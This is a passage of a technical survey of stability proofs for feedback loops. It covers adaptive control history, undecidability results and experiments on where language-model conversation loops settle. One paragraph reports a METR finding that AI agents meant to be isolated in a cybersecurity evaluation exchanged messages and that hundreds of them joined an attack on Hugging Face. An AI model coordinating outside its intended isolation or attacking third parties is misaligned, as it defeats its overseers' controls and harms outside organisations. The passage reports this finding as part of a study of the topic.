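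We can prove more about the loop if the bound on the model's error shrinks as the state approaches the target. If the true factor is 1.25 and the model's is 1.2, the error is 5% of the state, which is at most 0.1 for states between −2 and 2. A constant bound of 0.1 guarantees only that the loop ends within 0.33 of the target, whereas the 5% bound limits the real multiplier to at most 0.75, so the state converges to 0. But a percentage bound implies that the model is exact at the target, so the engineer must know that the real system stays at the target once it is there.

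A model that is too inaccurate for long forecasts can still be accurate enough for a stability proof. If the uncontrolled system's state grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, a model error of 0.01 per step can put the forecast off by 1.87 after 20 steps. In the controlled loop, an extra push of 0.01 per step moves the state by at most 0.033, because the controller keeps correcting the state.

The hard part is finding e, because the proof requires the largest error over the whole region, not the average error on test data. Suppose the model is within 0.02 of the measurements at a set of sampled states, every other state lies within 0.05 of a sample, and the error changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then e is 0.02 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.07. The first two numbers come from data, but the third is partly an assumption about the real system, since no finite set of measurements can rule out a wall between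 two samples. A fine grid of samples also takes more work than in the earlier check of V, because each sample is now a physical experiment.

The measurements have to cover the actions that the new controller will take, which may differ from those in old recordings. Training the controller further can therefore invalidate the bound. Allowing for the error can also reduce performance, as it did with the robot arm of Cirrincione and Fagiolini.

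### Controllers that adjust themselves

*Adaptive control* tries to correct errors in the model during operation instead of tolerating them. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how engineers in the 1950s wanted autopilots for aircraft whose response varied greatly with speed and altitude. An early method, the MIT rule, compared the aircraft's response with the desired response and moved the controller's settings in the direction that reduced the error. It had no stability proof, and engineers soon found that it could make a loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measured error.

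The MH-96, an early adaptive controller, flew on the third X-15, an American rocket plane. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains how it worked. A controller's feedback gain is how strongly it reacts to an error. Raising the gain makes the aircraft follow commands more closely, until the reactions become so strong that they cause oscillations. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected the first signs of oscillation and then lowered them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains.

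On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded an X-15's controls during a climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading and, after peaking at 266,000 feet, entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but into an upside-down dive. The MH-96, the aircraft's adaptive flight controller, then began to oscillate and prevented him from recovering from the dive. The aircraft broke apart and Adams died. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only fatal loss of a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

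Researchers disagree about how much the controller was to blame. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With the original controller, the simulated aircraft drifted and dived much as the real one had, but with a modern adaptive controller it completed the flight. They concluded that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe. But they had designed it for this type of fault, and they replaced the pilot with an automatic control loop. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, attribute the loss to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions, an explanation that a simulation without a pilot can't test.

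### Proofs that assumed the right structure

From the 1960s, engineers used Lyapunov functions to design adaptive controllers that they could prove stable. A small example shows the idea. Let the state change at the rate

dx/dt = ax + u,

where nobody knows a. The controller applies u = −kx and raises its gain k at the rate dk/dt = x². Take

V = ½x² + ½(k − a − 1)².

The first term changes at the rate (a − k)x² and the second at the rate (k − a − 1)x². Their sum is −x², so V falls whenever x is not zero. Therefore x and k stay bounded, and x converges to 0. V depends on the unknown a, but the controller uses neither a nor V. The gain need not settle at any particular value, so the controller can succeed without learning a.

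The proof covers every value of a, but only for systems of this form. If the action pushed in the opposite direction, raising k would drive x further away, and the larger x would raise k still faster. The general theorems depend on similar assumptions. *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists them for one family of controllers: the engineer must know the delay before an action takes effect, an upper limit on the complexity of the equations, and whether an action initially pushes the output up or down.

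In the small example, a constant disturbance keeps x slightly away from 0, so x² stays positive and the gain k rises forever. This is harmless in the equations, where a higher gain only makes the loop more stable. But in a real machine, some part always responds too slowly for a very high gain, so the loop can become unstable.

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated a system that the controller's designer believed to follow dy/dt = −y + 2u, where y is the output and u is the command. The real system also had a well-damped lag, lasting only a fraction of a second, between the command and its effect. The system without the lag is stable at any feedback gain, but when the lag is included, a standard stability calculation gives an upper limit of about 17.

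In one simulation, Rohrs and colleagues asked for a constant output and added a small oscillating disturbance. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but the gain drifted upwards until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. They found that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and that the delay grows with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so half the disturbance takes four times as long to destabilise the loop. If a test ends before then, the controller appears to work.

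They also found a faster way for the loop to become unstable. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the lag delays each correction by half a cycle, so the correction reinforces the error it should remove. A command or disturbance at that frequency made the loop unstable, but a command at half that frequency did not.

They proved that the adjustment mechanism can amplify some signals without limit, but their argument that this destabilises the whole loop was heuristic and relied on simulations. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) later published a journal version under the same title, and an editor's note introduced it as a paper that had provoked discussion for years.

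### Robust adaptive control

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two broad responses. One keeps the adjustment rule and requires *persistent excitation*, meaning commands varied enough to keep revealing how the system behaves. The other changes the rule so that the settings can't drift. In the small example, the engineer could do this in several ways:

- **A cap.** The gain stops rising at a fixed maximum. This works if the maximum is high enough to stabilise the modelled system and low enough for the fast dynamics that the model omits.
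- **A dead zone.** The controller stops adjusting when x is small enough for disturbances alone to explain it. The engineer needs a bound on the disturbances.
- **Leakage.** The gain constantly decays, so that dk/dt = x² − σk. If a is 1 and σ is 0.01, the loop settles 0.1 away from the target even without any disturbance.

Each change replaces exact knowledge of the structure with a limit that someone must still supply. The early guarantees were also weak. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that a general solution from 1988 bounded the effect of disturbances, but the bounds grew so fast with parameter uncertainty that they guaranteed only negligible robustness. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that when there are unmodelled dynamics, guarantees often hold only for some starting states.

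Three decades after Rohrs, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) gave a stronger answer in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They proved that a projection rule, which holds the controller's settings within fixed limits, keeps every signal bounded for any starting state and any command. The theorem covers systems that the designer models with a single state variable, and a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. It guarantees bounded signals, but not convergence to the desired output.

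### Missing variables and connections

An error bound compares the model's next state with the real one from the same starting state. If the model leaves out a variable, the real system can move to different next states from what the model represents as a single state. Suppose the motor in the worked example can push with a force of 1 when cool but only 0.5 when hot, and the model leaves out its temperature. The model is exactly right while the motor is cool, but when the motor is hot, the region of attraction shrinks from ±5 to ±2.5, and a loop that starts at 4 diverges.

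An engineer who knew about the heat could treat the lost force as a disturbance of up to 0.5 and prove the guarantee for the smaller region. One who didn't know could run any number of tests with a cool motor and measure an error of zero each time. A measured bound covers only the values that the hidden variables took during the measurements.

The certificate can help detect some of these errors during operation. At x = 1, with disturbances of up to 0.3, the example's next state must lie between 0.4 and 1. A reading of 1.1 from an accurate sensor proves that the model or the disturbance bound is wrong. But the warning may come too late. At x = 4, the hot motor's effect is detectable at once, but the motor is already too weak to bring the state back.

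Connections between systems that are missing from the models can be harder to find, because each system may match its own model perfectly. As in the small-gain example, two parts that are stable alone can be unstable together. Treating the other part as a bounded disturbance doesn't help, because the disturbance grows along with the state. In larger groups, much weaker links can cause instability. For example, a thousand loops that each follow x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) when alone become unstable together if each loop adds more than about 0.03% of its state to every other loop at each step.

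A model of a feedback loop can be wrong about which systems are connected. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which it intended its AI agents to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It also found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, which tests of single agents would have missed. A model of one agent and its own test environment would have left out part of the feedback loop, because the agent also received inputs from other agents and sent outputs back to them. Any proof based on that model would have relied on the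 false assumption that the agents were isolated.

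## Discrete actions, text states and the limits of computation

The certificates described so far apply to numerical states, and most assume that the controller can apply arbitrarily small inputs. A language-model agent chooses among discrete actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and much of its state is text. Both differences limit what anyone can prove about the loop. Some stability questions also have no general method of solution, even for simple numerical systems.

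### Coarse actions

If u can only be −1, 0 or 1 in the system from the worked example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the controller can do nothing while the absolute value of x is below 0.5 and otherwise push x towards zero. An agent that can add or remove only whole servers is similarly restricted.

From a start of 0.3, x grows to 0.36, 0.43 and 0.52. The controller then pushes x to −0.38, and it starts growing in the negative direction. Zero is an unstable equilibrium because the controller does not oppose small errors. A few starting values, such as 5/6, lead to exactly zero, but the slightest disturbance then sends the state away again. The loop does not converge to zero in general, so no Lyapunov function can prove that it does.

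We can prove that the loop ends in a band around zero:

- If the absolute value of x is at least 0.5 and below 5, the next step reduces it. Above 0.6, the push lowers x by 1 − 0.2x, which gets larger as x falls, so the path can't stall on the way down.
- If the absolute value of x is below 0.6, it stays below 0.6. Values under 0.5 grow by 20%, to less than 0.6, and a push sends values between 0.5 and 0.6 to between −0.4 and −0.28.

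Every path that starts between −5 and 5 therefore enters the band from −0.6 to 0.6 and stays there. Engineers call this *practical stability*, meaning convergence to a small set around the target instead of to the target itself.

Changing the threshold helps only a little. The best threshold, about 0.42, narrows the band to ±0.5. A finer list of actions helps more. If the smallest push is 0.1 and larger ones are still available, the band can shrink to ±0.05. The state's position within the band is hard to predict because the gap between two nearby states that receive the same push grows by 20% at each step.

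### Texts as states

A language model reads a *context*, which is a sequence of tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with fixed weights and a limited context is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The state is the context, and each step adds a token and, once the context is full, drops the oldest. For an agent with tools, the state also has to include the files, accounts and people that the tools reach.

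A model with 100,000 possible tokens and 100,000 positions has 100,000^100,000, or 10^500,000, possible full-length contexts. Each leads to at most 100,000 others, but there are too many contexts to list even a tiny fraction of them. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, a much smaller model from 2020, has about 10^9,632 possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text.

Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones by assuming that only b tokens can sensibly follow any given text. If b is 10, about 10^100,004 contexts remain, still far too many to list. The estimate also leaves out contexts that a faulty tool or an attacker could create by inserting strange text.

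The size of the state space is one difficulty, and the lack of a natural distance between texts is another. For a drone, the distance between two states follows from physics, and nearby states usually behave alike. One could count the tokens in which two texts differ, but even a single stray space can make a command delete a whole disk instead of one folder.

Under this distance, every equilibrium is also trivially stable by Lyapunov's definition, which concerns only paths that start close enough to the equilibrium. Two different texts differ by at least one token, so the only text within half a token of an equilibrium is the equilibrium itself, and a path that starts there stays there. The definition therefore holds even if a one-token change leads the system away from the equilibrium. The region of attraction and forward-invariant sets are still useful concepts, because their definitions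 can refer to particular sets of texts.

Gradients have no predefined meaning for text either. Counterexample searches for the earlier certificates moved a state gradually in the direction that increased V fastest, but there are no intermediate states between two tokens. A decrease in V is meaningful only after someone has assigned a number to every text, and no obvious choice of number follows from the text itself.

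An *embedding* converts a text into a list of numbers, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can use the distances and directions between these lists to measure whether a loop's outputs are becoming more alike. Tacheny (2025) does this in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, but treats the text as the state and the embedding only as a way of observing it. He makes no claim about convergence in the limit, and notes that nobody can verify the smoothness conditions of classical theorems for such loops.

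An embedding doesn't determine what happens next, so it is not a state. Two texts can have almost the same embedding but differ in an account number, and so lead to different actions. Most points in the embedding space also correspond to no text. Tacheny uses a similarity score calibrated on human judgements, with a threshold set so that at least 95% of the pairs people consider very similar score above it. This doesn't limit how many dissimilar pairs also score above it, so two texts that pass the threshold may still differ in something important.

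### Sampling and certainty

A language model gives each token a score z. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z/τ), where the temperature τ controls how often unlikely tokens appear. Since e to any power is positive, every token has a positive probability.

If a model can continue a text in a declared safe set into one outside it, the model has a positive probability of leaving the set, so the set isn't forward-invariant with certainty. That probability may be tiny, and computers round the smallest probabilities to zero, but nobody should rely on this accident of rounding for safety.

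Zekri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of the chain's contexts nevertheless approach a unique *stationary distribution*, which one more step leaves unchanged, whatever the original prompt was. This convergence does not guarantee safety, because every full-length context, including the harmful ones, has a positive probability in that distribution.

Their bound on the speed of convergence is also of little use for a large model. After n tokens, with K positions in the context, the remaining difference is at most

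(1 − 2ε)^(n/K − 1), with n/K rounded down,

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full-length context to another in K steps. The probabilities of all the contexts reachable in K steps add up to 1, so with 10^500,000 contexts, ε is at most 10^−500,000. The bound then stays close to 1 for more than 10^500,000 tokens. Zekri and colleagues illustrate it with ε set to 10^−6, which is far too high for a chain of this size. Their experiment on convergence used a toy model with two tokens and three positions. It converged in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and in about 30 at a temperature of 2, but had not converged after a million steps at 0.2.

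Many systems use *truncated sampling*, which sets the probability of all but the most likely tokens to zero. Some sets of texts can then be forward-invariant with certainty, but proving this for a given set requires showing that, for every text in the set, truncation removes every token that would lead out of the set.

Truncation can also remove the unique stationary distribution. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives a short proof of convergence that requires every context to be reachable from every other and the chain not to cycle with a fixed period. A truncated chain can break the first condition by getting stuck repeating a phrase. If the model always picks the most likely token, it must eventually repeat a full context, because there are only finitely many contexts, and from then on it cycles.

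An external check gives a more useful guarantee. A program between the model and its tools can block any payment above $100, whatever the model writes. If the program works and the agent has no other way to pay, no single payment can exceed $100. The agent could still make fifty payments of $100, so limiting total spending requires the program to keep a running total. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but doesn't restrict its text.

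### Loops that settle by failing

Since certainty is often unavailable, an analyst can calculate the probability of failure instead. Suppose an agent's run continues at each step with probability 0.90, finishes safely with probability 0.06 and fails with probability 0.04. Finishing and failing are *absorbing* states, which a run never leaves once it enters them.

This run has a 10% chance of stopping at each step, so it is certain to settle eventually. The chance that it is still going after t steps is 0.9^t, which is 35% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. But the 10% includes a 4% chance of stopping in failure, so the agent fails 40% of the time.

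*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) gives the general calculation for chains with many temporary states. A matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between temporary states, and a matrix R holds the probabilities of moving from temporary states to absorbing ones. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the expected numbers of visits to each temporary state, and multiplying by R gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state. In the example, the expected number of visits is (1 − 0.9)⁻¹ = 10, so the probabilities are 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 and 10 × 0.04 = 0.4.

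A Lyapunov function can prove that a run ends without showing whether it ends in success or failure. Let V be 1 while the agent is running and 0 in both absorbing states, success and failure. V falls by 10% per step on average, which proves only that the run ends. To certify safety, let h be 0.4 while the agent is running, 0 after success and 1 after failure. The average of h one step later is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.4, so h is a supermartingale, and the earlier bound for supermartingales limits the chance of ever failing to 40%.

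Whether eventual success is certain therefore depends on which states are absorbing. *The 4/δ Bound* studies loops in which a language model revises its work until a verifier accepts it, and the verified state is the only absorbing state in its chain. If that state is reachable from every other state, eventual success is certain. Adding a second absorbing state for running out of money would remove that certainty.

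*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits absorbing chains to records of agents at work, with phases of the agent's activity as the temporary states. The following invented chain shows why it helps to have more than one of them. The agent can be on track or off track, and it can fail only from the second:

| Now | On track next | Off track next | Finishes | Fails | Chance of eventual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
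| On track | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 20% |
| Off track | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 60% |

A model with a single running state could match the 20% failure rate of runs that start on track, but it would badly underestimate the risk to a run that has just gone off track. If the table's per-step chance of getting back on track doubles to 0.40, and the chance of staying off track is reduced by the same amount, the failure rate from an on-track start drops to about 14%.

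When errors are permanent, small risks add up over long runs. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. To survive 1,000 steps with 99% probability, the risk per step can be at most about 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is that low would take around 300,000 test steps without a failure.

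This calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step of every surviving run. If half the runs had no risk and the other half had 0.2% per step, the average risk at the start would still be 0.1%, but 57% would survive 1,000 steps. The risk can also rise during a run, as it did in the running-sum experiment of Sinha and colleagues, where earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the worst-case error probability at any correct state instead of an average. In its example of twelve reasoning steps with a worst case of 3%, the chance of making no error is at least 0.97^12, or 69%. The paper acknowledges that its choice to model reasoning as a Markov chain needs empirical support.

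### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) proves that stability is undecidable, even with only two state variables, for loops whose update rules are piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) and may jump between pieces.

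The proof builds a computer out of such a loop. The computer's memory consists of two counters, which it can raise or lower by 1 and compare with zero. The loop represents a counter value w by any number from 1 − 1/2^w up to, but not including, 1 − 1/2^(w+1). For example, a counter at 3 is represented by a number from 0.875 up to, but not including, 0.9375. Halving the distance to 1 raises the counter by 1, and doubling it lowers the counter by 1. Each straight piece of the rule carries out one of the computer's instructions, and halting sends the state to zero. The loop then converges to zero from every starting state exactly when the computer halts from every configuration, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computer of this kind does.

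The jumps aren't essential. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 1999), the rule multiplies the state by a matrix A and clips each variable to the range from −1 to 1. Deciding whether all paths of such a loop converge stably to zero is also undecidable. The two papers left the following picture for loops made of straight pieces:

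| Rule | One variable | Two variables | Three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps allowed | Open | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Continuous | Decidable | Open | Undecidable |

The loop with coarse actions belongs in the top left cell. It was easy to analyse by hand, but Blondel and colleagues knew of no algorithm that works for every loop of that kind.

A small ReLU network can reproduce the clipping exactly, so stability is also undecidable for linear systems with ReLU network controllers. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) credits this result to earlier work by Milan Korda and proves the same for model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans some steps ahead and carries out the first. Stability is undecidable even with a one-step plan, three state variables and six inputs. Confining the states to a box doesn't make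 the general problem decidable either.

In the 1970s, the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide stability for continuous-time systems with polynomial equations. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether such a system converges from every starting point, even when every term in the equations has degree three. The theorem applies once the number of variables is large enough, and doesn't settle the question for small systems.

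It is still possible to prove that a particular loop is stable. For clipped linear loops, Blondel and colleagues give a procedure that finds a proof whenever the loop is stable. It first checks that the loop is stable without clipping. It then computes where the box of all states with coordinates from −1 to 1 ends up after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when the result lies strictly inside the box. From then on, clipping no longer changes the state, so the stability proof for the unclipped loop applies.

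If the loop is unstable, the procedure may run forever, and no time limit can fix this. For infinitely many values of n, some loop with n variables reaches zero from every starting state but takes more than 2^n steps from some of them. The same is true if 2^n is replaced with any other computable function of n.

### Stable systems without a polynomial certificate

Sum-of-squares programs look for polynomial Lyapunov functions, and some stable systems have none. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function*, gave a simple example:

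dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y.

The Lyapunov function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves that every path converges to zero, but x can grow first. On the path that starts at x = 1 and y = 10, x rises to about 810 before it falls.

A path that starts at x = 1 and y = k later passes through x = e^(k−1)/k and y = 1, and V must be lower there than at the start. Suppose V were a polynomial that grows without bound away from zero, as this kind of proof requires. Its value at the later point would grow exponentially with k, but its starting value would grow only like a power of k. For large k, V would then rise along the path, so no such polynomial can work. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that ratios of polynomials fail for this system too.

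The example rules out only a proof for the whole plane. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a theorem that if a polynomial system converges exponentially in a bounded region near its target, it has a polynomial Lyapunov function in that region. An engineer who needs a guarantee for a bounded region can therefore still look for a polynomial, though its degree may be high.

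Without exponential convergence, even a local polynomial may not exist. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives an example of degree seven, and Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a simpler one of degree three. In their system, the distance r from the target and the angle θ follow

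dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ) and dθ/dt = r².

The path moves outwards at some angles and inwards at others, but it ends each full turn closer to the origin. The function V = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) adjusts r² for the angle, so it decreases everywhere along the path. No polynomial can do this, but Liu and Fitzsimmons also give a ratio of polynomials that does.

### What remains possible

Löfberg points out that a general method has to allow inconclusive answers, check only sufficient conditions, or run forever on some problems. Cao and colleagues' system allows inconclusive answers, labeling each proposed certificate as verified, rejected or unresolved. Incomplete methods can still be useful. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) generated about a thousand piecewise linear loops with up to four state variables and automatically proved about 300 of them bounded.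 The other 700 or so may be unbounded, or the method may have failed to find a proof.

Designers can also choose a class of systems for which an algorithm can decide stability. Linear loops have a simple test, and so do the clipped linear loops if the matrix A is symmetric. For a continuous rule f of one variable with f(0) = 0, the loop converges stably to 0 from every starting point exactly when f(x) and f(f(x)) are both below x for every positive x and both above x for every negative x. The overcorrecting car from the first section, with f(x) = −0.9x, meets this condition because f(f(x)) = 0.81x.

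A *finite abstraction* groups infinitely many states into a finite number of cells. An arrow connects one cell to another if any state in the first can move into the second, so every real path follows the arrows. If no route along the arrows leads to an unsafe cell, the loop is safe. A *ranking function* can be used to show that the loop also reaches its goal. It assigns each cell a whole number that falls at every step until the loop reaches the goal. Because the number can't fall below zero, the loop must eventually get there.

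Both work on the loop with coarse actions. For starts with an absolute value below 4, the band below 0.6 is cell 0, and the values from 0.6 to 4 are divided into 17 cells of width 0.2, numbered outwards. Each push from one of these 17 cells lowers the absolute value by more than 0.2 or sends the state straight into the band, so the cell number falls by at least one per step. The loop therefore reaches the band within 17 steps, although it takes only nine when it starts just below 4.

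*On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) uses a graph of this kind to decide, at limited precision, whether a piecewise affine system reaches a target. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it did for the earlier sample grids.

A language model with a limited context has finitely many states, so undecidability doesn't apply to the model alone. An algorithm could in principle examine all 10^500,000 contexts. If the agent can also read and write files with unlimited storage, it can run any computer program, and whether it will ever stop becomes undecidable.

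An abstraction of a language-model agent would group texts by facts that a program can check, such as whether the tests pass or how much money is left. Because plain sampling lets the model write anything, the abstraction needs a transition for every action that the tools permit. Only the tools' rules and external checks remove transitions. For example, if a program stops the agent after 50 tool calls, the number of calls left is a ranking function, and the agent makes at most 50 calls whatever the model writes, though it may not have completed its task by then.

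## What language-model loops do when left to run

Nobody can yet prove where an ordinary language-model loop will end up, so researchers run such loops and measure what happens. Many seem to settle. Repeated rewriting stays on one theme, and conversations between two copies of a model often end in the same kind of exchange. But most of these experiments only measure how similar the texts are over a few dozen steps, so calling the results "attractors" greatly overstates the evidence.

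### Rewriting a sentence fifty times

Tacheny gave a small version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and asked for a slightly more natural version that preserved the meaning exactly. He fed each output back as the next input for 50 steps at a temperature of 0.8. In a second loop, he started from the same sentence but asked the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. He reports one run of each loop.

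He compared the texts by their embeddings, on a scale where 1 indicates the same meaning. In the rewriting loop, consecutive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the start was mostly below 0.2. A program that looks for runs of similar consecutive texts placed steps 21 to 50 of the rewriting loop in one cluster and found no clusters in the negation loop.

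A loop can hold a steady similarity of 0.75 without reaching an equilibrium, because different sentences can have the same similarity score. The rewritten sentences that Tacheny prints were still changing at step 50. By then the sentence had grown from 11 words to 27, and "generations" had become "time zones". Every version from step 24 onwards mentions emotion, which the original does not. The rewrites stayed on the same theme but changed the claim, even though the prompt instructed the model to preserve the meaning.

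The number of clusters also depends on the limit set for how far texts can lie from a cluster's centre. The program divided the same run into five clusters with a narrower limit and found only one with a wider limit.

The lack of clusters in the negation loop is weak evidence of wandering. The program requires consecutive texts to be similar, so it would find no cluster in a loop that alternated forever between a claim and its opposite, even though that loop would be a cycle of two states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing settled into such cycles. Comparing each text with the one two steps before would reveal them.

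The rewriting loop might also have left its theme if the run had continued, because under plain sampling there is always some chance of leaving. It spent the last 29 steps in one cluster, but a loop with a 10% chance of leaving at each step would stay that long about 5% of the time. This run can therefore hardly rule out an average stay of about ten steps.

### Claude models talking to each other

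The best-known attractor in a language-model loop is the "spiritual bliss" state, which Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It appeared in conversations between two copies of the model. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

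Models also sometimes left an assigned task and fell into this pattern. IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* reports that models entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave them specific roles, including harmful ones. In one such test, a model assigned to elicit dangerous behaviour ended up exchanging poetry with its target.

Letting the models end the conversation was usually enough to avoid the attractor. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's finding that models with this option stopped after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual exchanges began. In the terms of the previous section, the option adds an absorbing state, and most conversations reached it before the attractor. The attractor therefore depended on a loop that forced the models to continue.

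Conversations between copies of later Claude models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of seven models with 200 conversations of 30 turns each. Each conversation began by telling the models, in varying words, that they could act freely. Conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in bliss 32% of the time, but none did from version 4.5 onwards. Between copies of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, 57–66% of conversations shrank to single emojis. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies could not stop talking.

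With 200 conversations per model, these shares are fairly precise. If none of a model's 200 conversations ended in bliss, the true rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but only for that model and those opening instructions. An engineer who had designed safeguards around the end state of Opus 4.1 would have had to redesign them for its successors.

### Different models in debate

Ko and Geiping tested whether such end states are specific to a model and whether one model can draw another towards its own. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as zoos and the death penalty. In *self-play*, both sides were copies of the same model. In *mixed play*, two different models debated each other, in 17 pairings drawn from seven models. They also ran shorter self-play debates with an eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5. They represented each reply by an embedding of 384 numbers and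 subtracted the average embedding for its topic, leaving mostly differences in how the models argued.

The self-play conversations started close together and then separated by model. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the opposing roles. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions.

The score they use to show that the regions are separate is less informative than it looks. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of its nearest rival by the spread of its own endpoints. They treat any value above 1 as separation, and all eight models pass, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But the score can never fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the first set's spread plus the average squared distance from the second set to the first set's centre, so

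score = 1 + (rival's squared distance from the model's centre) / (model's own spread).

Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, which means that each of the four had endpoints that were farther from its own centre, on average, than the nearest other model's endpoints were. Gemini Flash scored 4.08 and has a clearly separate region, but the scores of about 1.5 for Grok 4.1 and Nemotron give no evidence that they do.

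An attractor should also draw together paths that start apart. During self-play, the spread of replies across topics shrank by 13% to 40% for three models but grew for the other five. A wide region can still be an attractor, but to show this, researchers would have to start conversations well outside it and see whether they enter. These debates don't test this because they all began from similar openings.

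In mixed play, the two sides ended 24% closer together, on average, than the same two models did in self-play. The figure ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. To see which model had moved, Ko and Geiping took the line from model A's self-play endpoint s_A to model B's endpoint s_B, and measured how far along it A's mixed-play endpoint m_A lay:

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

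At α = 0, A has not moved towards B, and at α = 1 it has moved all the way to B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average α, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. In all five of Haiku's pairings, the partner moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards the partner. On average, models moved more sideways than along the line from A to B, with sideways movement of 0.73 to 0.89 times the line's length.

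Chance alone can make α positive. Any single self-play debate ends some distance from the model's average endpoint. From that point, a new debate's endpoint and the partner's endpoint both usually lie in the direction of the average, so random variation looks like movement towards the partner. If A's random variation accounts for a quarter of the squared distance between the two self-play endpoints, α will average about 0.25 even if B has no influence. Running self-play twice on every topic would show how much of α is due to chance.

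Scores for conversational style don't have this bias, and they suggest that models have some influence on their partners. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate each reply for traits such as flattery and comments on the conversation. Haiku commented on the conversation far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more than they did in self-play. In Anthropic's test, the conversation was also the most common topic between copies of Haiku 4.5. The two experiments used different prompts, so their agreement is better evidence of a stable trait than either result alone.

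The debates also show that embeddings may reveal little about what the models claim. Copies of Grok 4.1 on opposite sides ended with similar embeddings but still disagreed about the proposition.

### Drift that levels off

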